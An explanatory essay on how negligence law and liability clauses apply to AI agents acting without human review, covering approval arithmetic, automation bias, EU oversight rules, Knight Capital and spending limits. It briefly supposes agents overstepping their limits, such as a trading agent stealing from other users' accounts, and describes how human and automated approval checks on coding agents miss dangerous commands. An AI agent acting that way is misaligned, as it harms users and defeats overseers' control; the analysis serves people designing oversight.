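# Human approval steps, negligence and contract liability for AI agents that act at machine speed

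## How negligence and liability clauses assume a human decision

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions through tools towards a goal. Companies use AI agents to write code, answer customers, buy goods and move money. When an agent makes an expensive mistake, two sets of rules usually determine who bears the loss. These are the law of negligence, which makes people and companies pay for harm their carelessness causes, and the contract between the business that sold the agent and the business that uses it. Lawyers built both around situations in which a person made, or at least approved, the decision that went wrong, but an AI agent can make thousands of decisions a day that nobody looks at.

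Lawyers disagree about how serious this problem is. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) accepts that AI weakens the direct link between what a human intended and what the system did. He still argues that tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) needs only targeted refinements, because courts have faced similar difficulties before, for instance in medical malpractice cases where a treatment's effect was uncertain. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, took a similar view in its July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the main conclusion as reassuring: English law is generally flexible enough to handle disputes over non-deliberate AI harm with familiar doctrines.

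Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that the existing rules, together with contract terms that limit liability, distance the companies that create AI products from the harm those products do and make an injured person less likely to recover anything.

### From instruction to result

A shop might use an AI agent to buy stock. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as keeping the shelves full at the lowest price. A large language model, which is software trained to produce text, plans the work by splitting the goal into smaller jobs: checking the stock records, looking up prices, choosing a seller and placing the order. For each job, the model selects a tool, usually ordinary code that queries a database or sends a request to a seller's system. The tool carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step.

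*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), identifies autonomy, planning and the ability to act through tools as the features that matter for liability. The paper reports the discussions of a working group of more than 20 lawyers. Earlier generative AI mostly produced outputs that a person then acted on, whereas an AI agent takes actions itself.

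An AI agent's tools and access controls are mostly deterministic, so the same request gives the same result. The model that plans its actions is not deterministic, so the same instruction can lead to different steps on different days, including steps that neither its maker nor its user contemplated. A tool that is working perfectly can therefore carry out a wrong order. The last chance to stop that order comes after the model chooses an action and before the tool executes it, which may be only a fraction of a second unless someone has built in a pause.

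A human checkpoint is a point at which the AI agent must wait for a person to approve, change or refuse an action. In the shop, the order stays in a queue until a buyer approves it. Under supervision, a person watches the AI agent and can stop it, but the agent does not wait for approval of each action. With no oversight, the orders go out without anyone watching or approving them.

Someone may still review the agents' actions later. IMDA gives the example of a company whose AI agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases once a week. By then the only remedy is to undo a bad purchase, and the paper suggests that such a company might negotiate a contractual right to reverse purchases within a week.

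The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't clearly distinguish between these arrangements. Tschider borrows a definition from three other legal scholars, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who use it to mean an individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. She counts a person who supervises an AI-enabled nuclear reactor as in the loop, but not a person who reviews content-moderation decisions afterwards. A supplier that promises "a human in the loop" may therefore be promising that someone will approve every act, or only that someone will be at a screen.

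An AI agent usually involves several businesses. The developer makes the underlying model, the supplier builds an agent on that model and sells it, and the deployer uses it. IMDA divides the chain further, treating the makers of tools and the makers of the platforms on which suppliers build as separate categories. A third party is someone who suffers harm and has no contract with the party they want to hold liable. As a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it, so a third party generally has to rely on tort.

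### What a negligence claimant has to prove

The elements of negligence are much the same across common law countries. A claimant needs all of them:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. Courts in Singapore ask whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the relationship between the two was close enough (lawyers call this proximity), and whether policy reasons, such as the contracts already in place between the parties, count against a duty.
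- Breach: the defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable person or firm in its position would have done.
- Causation: the breach caused the claimant's loss.
- Remoteness: the loss was of a type that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.
- Loss: the claimant suffered damage that it can prove and put a figure on.

Remoteness is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the law generally requires only that the type of harm be foreseeable, not the manner in which it happened. One view in IMDA's working group was that a company that deploys a trading AI agent can foresee financial loss, if only from bad trades, so it would not escape liability on the ground that the loss came from the agent stealing from other users' accounts. Type and manner can be hard to distinguish, though, and the group also expected that more general-purpose AI agents might one day cause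 types of harm that nobody foresaw.

Nothing in the list requires that a person took the particular decision that caused the loss. What the list does require is that some person or company could have behaved differently at some earlier point, and should have. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential American summary of the law which H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter in an online casebook, reprints, puts it like this: "A person acts negligently if the person does not exercise reasonable care". A company is a person in law and an AI agent is not. A claimant whose loss began with something an AI agent did must therefore work back to a choice that people made, perhaps about how to build it or about how much money to let it spend unattended. (Separate rules on authority and vicarious liability decide when one person must answer for the acts of another, and product liability law makes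 producers pay for some defective products without proof of fault.)

The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from a case about an absent employee. In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York with five others and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat. But the bargee, the attendant who looked after the barge, had left the evening before, so nobody was aboard to see the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

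Did her owner have to keep a man on board? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, saw no general rule, and said that the owner's duty depended on three variables. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where P is the probability that the accident happens, L is the gravity of the injury if it does, and B is the burden of adequate precautions, which usually means their cost. (The copy of the opinion on the legal website Justia prints the sign the wrong way round, although the words beside it are correct.)

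Suppose a warehouse has a 2% chance each year of a fire that would do $400,000 of damage, and a $5,000 repair to the sprinklers would remove the risk. The expected loss (P × L) is $8,000, which is more than the cost of the repair (B), so an owner who skips the repair is negligent. If the repair would only halve the risk, its cost should be compared with the $4,000 of expected loss it removes, and the owner is not negligent for skipping it.

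Hand put no figures on the variables in his formula. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded, that tugs were constantly moving barges in and out in the haste of wartime, and that careless work was to be expected. He also accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the man had an excuse for being away. The bargee had no excuse and had been gone for the 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

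The court's treatment of causation is also useful for thinking about human oversight, because it makes a person's absence matter legally to the extent that their presence would have changed the outcome. The bargee's absence did not count against the owner for the collision, since the tug's men would have ignored him if he had protested about the mooring lines. It did count for the sinking, because he would have found the leak and called for help, so the owner recovered only two thirds of that part of the loss.

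The formula was first used to decide when a person had to be present, and B in the original case was largely the cost of keeping one there. It is imprecise, because in most disputes nobody can measure P or L with much confidence. The *Restatement* lists the same considerations (likelihood, severity and burden) as the main factors to weigh, without turning them into an equation.

### Gross negligence and wilful misconduct

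Contracts often require fault more serious than ordinary negligence before a party has to pay, or before a cap on its liability stops applying. The two usual terms for such fault are gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and their exact meanings vary by jurisdiction.

In Massachusetts, gross negligence is a matter of degree. *Gross Negligence*, a jury instruction that the state's courts use mostly in wrongful death cases, defines it as a failure to use even slight care, and as an extreme departure from what a reasonably careful person or company would do. Its questions for jurors include whether the defendant was "impatient with reasonable precautions" or "deliberately inattentive". The defendant can be a company, and jurors may add up several separate failures. But impatience and deliberate inattention are states of mind, so a juror looking for them will have to look at the people who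 ran the company's system.

Fahey (2020), writing for New York's highest court in *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litig*, repeated that gross negligence differs from ordinary negligence in kind as well as degree. To defeat a limit on liability in a commercial contract, conduct must "smack" of intentional wrongdoing or show reckless indifference to the rights of others.

Even gross negligence defeats only some limits on liability. The case concerned 5,337 home loans that Morgan Stanley companies had pooled for investors under contracts whose only remedy for a defective loan was to fix it or buy it back. The investors' trustee alleged gross negligence to claim more, and lost. The court held that in a claim purely for breach of contract, gross negligence overrides only a clause that excludes liability altogether or limits it to a nominal sum. On that reasoning, a limit of a year's fees negotiated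 at arm's length between two businesses would probably survive an allegation of gross negligence in New York, unless the contract itself lifted the limit.

Wilful misconduct depends even more on what somebody knew. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Wilful misconduct and deliberate breach* explains that the phrase has no fixed meaning in English law and depends largely on the contract and the facts. The law firm takes its guidance from *De Beers v Atos*, a 2010 High Court decision about a software project. The court held that the term covers a person who knows he is committing a breach of duty and intends to, or who is reckless, meaning that he does not care whether he commits one.

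The judgment in *Micro Anvika Ltd & Ors v TNT Express Worldwide (Euro Hub) NV* quotes an older formulation that is very close to this. It requires either an intention to do "something which the actor knows to be wrong" or a reckless act by someone who is aware that loss may result and does not care. Recklessness is easier to prove, but it also requires an actor who is aware of the risk.

Courts have already had to decide whose knowledge counts when computers make the deals. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, which IMDA discusses, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led two trading programs to make trades at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted the trades reversed, arguing that the other side knew they were a mistake. The majority considered what the other side's programmer knew when writing the program, and found no such knowledge. The minority would have asked whether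 any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have seen an obvious error.

Those programs were deterministic, so their programmer's intentions were a fair guide to what they would do. With an AI agent, a court can learn much less from the programmer's state of mind. IMDA leaves open whether the majority's approach carries over to AI agents, and points out that the minority's approach could make businesses less sure that a completed deal would stand. When an AI agent follows its instructions, the difficulty mostly disappears, since a court can look to the person who gave them.

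### A specimen liability clause

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's specified losses, such as the cost of third-party claims. A liability cap is the most a party can owe under a contract, often twelve months' fees. Indemnities and ordinary promises to pay can both be fault-based, meaning that a party pays only if it was negligent, grossly negligent or guilty of wilful misconduct.

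Here is a short specimen of one, of the kind that a supplier of business software might offer, with the words that presuppose a person in italics:

> 1. The Supplier shall pay the Customer for loss that the Supplier's *negligence* *causes*.
> 2. The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the fees payable for twelve months.
> 3. The Customer shall *review* the outputs of the Service *before relying on them*.

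| Words in the clause | Person whom they presuppose | What that person did or could have done |
|---|---|---|
| "negligence" | Someone at the supplier who designed, tested or ran the AI agent | Chose to take less care than a reasonable firm would |
| "causes" | The same person, had they been careful | Could have stopped the loss |
| "review" | An employee of the customer who reads each output | Knew, or would have known, that it was wrong |
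| "before relying on them" | An employee who decides whether to act on the output | Chose to go ahead, and could have stopped |

Only the cap in the second sentence works the same way whether a person or software acted. The third sentence fits AI agents least well. It makes sense for software that drafts a report or recommends a price, because a person can review the output before using it. When an AI agent places an order, the output is the order, so no one can review it first unless the deployer has added a human checkpoint.

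Many contracts lift the liability cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. These exceptions also assume a person who was at least indifferent to an obvious risk and, for wilful misconduct, usually knew about it.

Review terms have critics even where a review is possible. Tschider argues that companies now use contracts to make consumers supervise AI that they do not and cannot understand, and that a human in this position can end up shielding the company that made the product. Suppliers can reasonably reply, at least when they deal with other businesses, that a deployer knows what it is using the AI agent for and can add safeguards for that use which a developer or supplier far up the chain could not have anticipated. Some members of IMDA's group made much the same point, while others thought that developers had the most control and should carry more of the responsibility.

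### The purchasing AI agent: an invented case

A hypothetical food wholesaler pays a supplier $120,000 a year for a purchasing AI agent. Their contract contains the specimen clause, so the cap is $120,000. The agent places 3,000 orders a day at an average of $2,000 each, which commits the wholesaler to spending about $6 million a day.

One night the agent misreads a price feed, the stream of current market prices it uses to decide what to pay. Over the next four hours it places 900 wrong orders, on average one every sixteen seconds, and nobody looks at any of them before they go out. It overpays by $1,500 on each, for a total loss of $1.35 million.

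A grower has already shipped perishable goods against some of them, and has no contract with the supplier of the AI agent or the developer of its underlying model.

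## Testing whether a human checkpoint can work

Under the specimen clause, the food wholesaler had to review the AI agent's outputs before relying on them. On the night of the 900 wrong orders nobody did, and it isn't obvious that anybody could have. Someone judging a deployment can test this with four questions, in this order:

1. How many decisions does the AI agent make, and how many in its busiest hour?
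2. How long does a proper review of one decision take?
3. Can anyone undo the act afterwards, and for how long?
4. Can the reviewer see the error, and do they have the power to refuse?

Counting the approval requests and timing the reviews come first because they require only a log and a stopwatch. If the reviews would take more time than the reviewers have, the checkpoint can't work, and there is no need to study the reviewers' attention.

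### Counting decisions and timing reviews

The wholesaler's AI agent places 3,000 orders a day. Suppose that a proper review takes two minutes, which gives a buyer time to check that the warehouse needs the goods and to compare the price with a second source. That makes 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, of review a day. In general,

reviewers needed = decisions per day × minutes per review ÷ 480

where 480 is the number of minutes in an eight-hour shift. The wholesaler would need 12.5 reviewers. At $60,000 each they would cost about $750,000 a year, more than six times what it pays for the AI agent. Even this is probably too low. Few people can read orders for eight hours without a break, and if the AI agent buys seven days a week while its reviewers work five, the number rises to 17.5 and the cost to $1.05 million.

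The two-minute figure is an assumption, and a deployer can replace it with a measurement. It could plant some errors in a batch of old orders, give the batch to its buyers, and time the buyers who find the errors.

Averages also understate the workload in busy hours. On the bad night the AI agent placed 225 wrong orders an hour, so spending two minutes on each would have taken seven or eight reviewers in the middle of the night. A single clerk keeping pace would have had sixteen seconds per order. If the approval log records times, this is easy to check afterwards, because a clerk whose approvals are sixteen seconds apart cannot have spent two minutes on any of them.

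A clerk who insisted on the full two minutes per order would have cleared 120 orders in the four hours and left the other 780 in the queue. Even if the clerk had approved every order, the delay would have reduced the loss, since 120 wrong orders lose $180,000 and 900 lose $1.35 million. But a business that bought an AI agent to place 3,000 orders a day is unlikely to accept a reviewer who can clear 240, and the reviewer will soon feel some pressure to click faster.

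Organisations usually limit the number of approvals by requiring them only above a certain value. This suits an organisation worried about one large mistake, but it can miss a small mistake repeated many times. The wholesaler's 900 wrong orders cost about $3,500 each (the usual $2,000 plus the $1,500 overpayment), so requiring its buyers to approve every order above $10,000 would have caught none of them.

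Sampling works better. If the software held back one order in twenty at random, one person could review the resulting 150 orders a day in five hours. This would do little to stop a single bad order, which would go straight through 19 times out of 20. It would work quite well against an error that repeats all night, provided that the reviewer can stop the AI agent as well as the order. On average, the first wrong order to reach the reviewer would be the twentieth, a little over five minutes after the error began. The reviewer would still have to be on duty and notice the error.

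### Whether anyone can undo the act

Speed matters less when a mistake is easy to reverse. Review after an act can replace approval before it if people can notice an error and act on it while the act is still reversible. In IMDA's example, a company reviews its AI agents' purchases weekly and has the right to reverse them within a week. This only just meets the condition, because a purchase made an hour after one review is almost a week old at the next, which leaves an hour to reverse it.

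The wholesaler's orders differ in how long they can be cancelled. A seller of tinned tomatoes may accept a cancellation until the lorry leaves the next morning, but the grower who had already shipped perishable goods couldn't get them back in a saleable state. So the wholesaler might hold for approval only the orders that it can't cancel once they are placed. If 240 of the day's 3,000 orders are for goods that leave within the hour, one person can spend two minutes on each in an eight-hour day.

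Anthropic makes a similar distinction in Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets most other actions through. Anthropic also grades harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

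A deployer sorting its AI agent's actions by whether they can be reversed should ask what reversal would take in practice. A bank may be able to recall a payment only if the recipient still has the money, and nobody can undo the disclosure of a customer's data once a stranger has read it.

### Whether the reviewer can see the error

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve the wrong thing. People tend to over-trust automated decisions even when evidence they can see contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. They also get worse at spotting anomalies the longer they watch a system that is working normally, an effect called vigilance decrement.

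Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, illustrates automation bias with a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire emergency. Every participant followed the robot instead of a clearly marked safe route, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Htin illustrates loss of vigilance with the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, and the pilots went for minutes without checking the engine instruments. When the autopilot cut out, they weren't alert enough to pull the aircraft out of its dive.

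A smoke-filled corridor and a cockpit are very different from a purchasing desk. There is newer, more relevant data on people who approve AI agents' requests on a screen, although much of it comes from companies that sell the agents.

Claude Code used to ask its user by default before each action. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of whether the checkpoint works, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve. The better measure is how often people refuse requests they should refuse.

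Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor and didn't tell which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests.

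The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed only 6 that they had stopped. Adding a human reviewer to the software would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it published the study to support a new default under which Claude Code interrupts people less. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with access to a live database, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Even if real engineers caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

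Anthropic's second comparison is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar habit among users of Cursor's AI programming agents, who stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

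People do seem to read some requests, however. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they wanted something else, not because it is dangerous, but the high rejection rate suggests that they read the plans. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and concerns what the user is trying to achieve, whereas a permission request may be the eightieth of the afternoon and concern a single command.

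As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to shift from approving its actions to supervising them. In a study reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that users gradually let Claude Code act without their approval at each step but interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Those percentages don't measure how many interruptions prevented harm.

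These findings all come from programming and may not carry over to buying lettuce. As a rough illustration, suppose the wholesaler samples one order in twenty and its night reviewer notices 13.6% of the wrong orders in the sample. On average, the reviewer would first catch one at about the 147th wrong order, after 39 minutes and a loss of some $220,000. That loss is much smaller than $1.35 million, but the delay is much longer than the five minutes expected if the reviewer noticed every wrong order sampled.

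The calculation optimistically assumes that each wrong order gives the reviewer an independent chance to notice the error. The AI agent had misread the price feed, so if the approval screen takes its "market price" from the agent, every wrong order will look right. The full team of reviewers, which costs $750,000 a year, could then approve all 900. Reviewers need information that doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the feed.

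Sometimes no such source exists. Htin gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns in the pixels that doctors can't see. A doctor can't verify the result by looking at the same image again, though a second test might settle the matter.

If a reviewer could in principle see an error, the design of the screen can make them more likely to catch it. Htin suggests having judges write down their reasoning before they see a sentencing program's risk score, so that the score doesn't anchor them, and then reconcile the two if they differ. Similarly, the wholesaler could ask a buyer to enter the price they expect before showing them the AI agent's price. That would slow the review, so the wholesaler would have to redo the arithmetic with the longer review time.

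The best check is the one Anthropic's vendor used. A deployer can plant errors in the queue, with a safeguard so that none goes out, and count how many its reviewers reject at the start and end of a shift. A supplier that promises human review could run the same test and show its customers the result.

### The power to refuse, and who takes the blame

Spotting an error doesn't help if the reviewer can't act on it. Some reviewers lack the authority to refuse. Others have it formally but know that their manager counts delayed orders but not prevented mistakes. Htin describes a similar problem among social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow the software and it discriminates. A log with no refusals is one sign of trouble, especially if the reviewers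 also missed the planted errors.

Knowing what the person is there to do helps in testing a checkpoint. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whose definition of a human in the loop Tschider borrows, classified the roles people play alongside algorithms. Htin applies some of those roles to negligence. A person in a friction role slows the system down on purpose, as the judge does by writing reasons first. A person in a resilience role acts as a fail-safe when the system meets a case it can't handle, and so needs to know when that happens. Htin uses "warm body" for an operator who is present but has no real influence.

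These roles call for different designs. Friction requires a queue that can be delayed, while resilience requires a warning, some training in how the system fails and enough time to take over. The clerk with sixteen seconds per order doesn't have enough time to take over, and the queue can't be delayed, so the clerk is a warm body in Htin's sense.

A less flattering reason to include a human reviewer is legal protection, the shield that Tschider warns about. Defendants have long argued that a claimant's own carelessness should reduce or defeat the claim, and she points out that a human in the loop gives them more chances to argue this. Under the specimen clause, the reviewer works for the wholesaler, so if the wholesaler sued, the supplier would probably point to the orders that the wholesaler's employee approved or should have reviewed.

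The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The standard example is a 2018 death in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was streaming a television talent show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide and brought no criminal charge against the company. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

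Htin attributes the driver's distraction to loss of vigilance, because people who passively watch a largely reliable system disengage and look for stimulation. This explanation has some merit, and Uber could have foreseen the problem. But she was a paid driver watching television in a moving car, and it's hard to argue that she did her job with reasonable care. A person can be careless in a role that somebody else designed badly, and civil courts can find more than one party at fault.

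Htin also overstates the case in writing that the driver "absolved" the failures of the design, since Uber did pay the family. The driver alone received a criminal penalty. A nominal reviewer may give a deployer an employee to blame but little protection, because employers are usually liable in civil law for their employees' carelessness at work.

### Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

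The EU's AI Act includes a legal version of the last of the four questions. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
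- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't generally require a human checkpoint, since supervision with a working stop button can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

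Htin's complaint about laws like this is that they require oversight to be present without ensuring that anyone has the capacity for it. That is only partly fair to Article 14, which is largely a list of capacities. It does leave out the quantities, though. It sets no maximum number of decisions per reviewer, no minimum time for each and no share of planted errors that a reviewer must catch, so companies will still have to do that arithmetic for themselves. (Htin would go further and build the quality of oversight into the standard of care.)

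Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

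Even then, Article 14 won't cover many AI agents. Annex III doesn't list buying inventory for a wholesaler. It doesn't list AI-based securities trading either, as the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, confirms in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Trading has its own rules, which mostly don't rely on a person approving each act.

### Preset limits in securities trading

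Long before AI agents existed, brokers' computers were sending orders faster than anyone could approve them. Regulators responded by requiring firms to set limits in advance and enforce them with software. The best illustration of why software enforcement is needed is a firm that had set a limit but hadn't connected it to any system that could enforce it.

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at the US broker Knight Capital lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In the preceding days a technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Incoming orders activated the old function. It should have stopped once a customer's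 order was filled, but it kept sending orders because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested the function.

The server therefore kept sending orders. Knight executed more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders, at a rate of almost 1,500 trades a second. It eventually lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

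Knight's staff had several chances to stop the faulty trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool issued no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits they were supposed to check the figures against, and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff trying to fix the fault then made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

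The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to any control that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. On average, those positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the orders almost at once.

A human check could also have prevented the loss if it had come at installation rather than during trading. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. The reviewer would have had eight servers to check, no time pressure and a clear right answer, while anyone watching the trading screen had to follow millions of trades with a tool that was running late.

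Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. (Its press release refers to 4 million orders, where the formal order counts executions.)

The rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with direct market access to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on total credit or capital. The controls must also reject orders with abnormal prices or sizes and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually. The rule does not require a person to approve individual orders.

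The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Such problems persist. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists recurring faults such as limits that are unreasonable for the firm's business and firms with no record of why they chose their limits. Its good practices include making sure that temporarily raised limits go back down.

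The EU rules are more specific. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after Brexit, firms that trade by algorithm must have:

- automatic blocks on orders outside set prices, values and volumes, and on excessive numbers of messages;
- a counter that disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on;
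- a means of immediately cancelling any or all unexecuted orders, which the regulation calls "kill functionality";
- real-time monitoring by people, with alerts within five seconds of the event.

At Knight's average pace, even an alert that appeared within five seconds could have come after about 7,400 trades and $850,000 of eventual losses, and someone would then have had to read it. The automatic blocks therefore have to prevent most of the losses.

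ESMA requires firms to have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks. A soft block warns a trader, who may override it, preferably by doing something active such as entering the order again. A trader can't override a hard block, either by changing its settings or by splitting one large order into several small ones. Changing the limit requires a proper review involving the firm's risk and compliance staff. FINRA recommends that staff write down why they released an order that triggered a soft block, and that someone else check the reasons.

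In a non-binding briefing, ESMA says trading is algorithmic if an algorithm chose the price, quantity or timing of an order, even if a person authorised the order before it went out. The firm therefore still needs automatic blocks. Some trading firms had people authorise orders, and ESMA expected them to argue that this took their trading outside the rules for algorithms. The briefing is a clear example of a regulator declining to treat human approval as a substitute for automatic controls.

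After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA reviewed firms' controls under these rules. It found that most firms had adopted them, but that practices often differed and weren't always robust. How well a limit works also depends on the number chosen for it.

### An aggregate limit for the wholesaler

An aggregate limit is a preset ceiling on the total that an AI agent may spend or change before software stops it. Suppose the wholesaler forecasts the cost of each night's orders and sets the limit $50,000 above the forecast. If each wrong order adds $1,500 in spending above the forecast, the 34th brings the excess to $51,000 and the software stops the agent. At one wrong order every sixteen seconds, that takes about nine minutes.

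| Control | Staff needed | Wrong orders sent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every order | 12.5 reviewers, about $750,000 a year | Anywhere from none to 900, depending on what the reviewers can see | Up to $1.35 million |
| Approval above $10,000 | Buyers to review the few large orders | 900 | $1.35 million |
| Aggregate limit of $50,000 over forecast | Someone to set the limit, and someone to investigate and restart | 34 | $51,000 |

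The limit depends on the wholesaler making three choices well. The forecast must come from somewhere other than the misread price feed, such as last week's invoices, or it will rise with the wrong prices and the limit will never trip. The limit should sit in the payment or ordering system, in ordinary code that the AI agent can't change. The wholesaler also has to decide how many false alarms it will accept. On a day when it expects to spend $6 million, $50,000 is less than 1%, so a frost that raises the price of tomatoes might stop the AI agent needlessly and leave shelves empty by morning.

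A false alarm at least gives a person a reasonable task. Whoever restarts the AI agent has one decision to make, knows that something unusual has happened and can spend twenty minutes on it. The limit also works even when each order looks plausible on its own, and splitting a large order into small ones doesn't avoid it.

Financial losses are easier to add up than other kinds of harm. A deployer whose AI agent edits customer records can cap the number of changes or deletions per hour, but one wrong deletion may do more damage than a thousand routine edits, so the total is a poor measure of harm. A human checkpoint may still be worthwhile for acts that could do this much damage, if they are few and the reviewer has time to examine them. Anthropic presents evidence against routine approval but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their businesses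 run on.

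## Applying negligence to a decision nobody reviewed

An aggregate limit would have stopped the food wholesaler's AI agent after 34 wrong orders. The wholesaler hadn't set one, so all 900 went out. No person decided to place any of them, so proving negligence requires showing that people were careless in something they did, or failed to do, before that night.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in the July 2026 statement by Lavy and colleagues, concludes that courts can usually use existing law to apply negligence to a decision nobody reviewed. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the Taskforce applies the ordinary questions about duty, breach, causation and foreseeability to the people and companies that develop, deploy and use an AI system.

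On this view, autonomy makes liability more likely. The Taskforce considers developers and deployers "highly likely" to be liable for harm that their AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". In another passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce says much will depend on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how much supervision it had or should have had. A business that chose to let software act alone can hardly use the lack of supervision as an excuse.

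The wholesaler is a fairly easy case for the Taskforce because buying at the wrong price is the most obvious way for a purchasing AI agent to fail. IMDA's working group in Singapore considered a harder case.

In its hypothetical, Alice's personal assistant is an AI agent that operates a web browser much as a person would. Company Y, which built the agent, tells users that it may sometimes act unexpectedly and that they remain responsible for what it does. Alice gives the agent access to an online document containing her personal and credit card details, and instructs it to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

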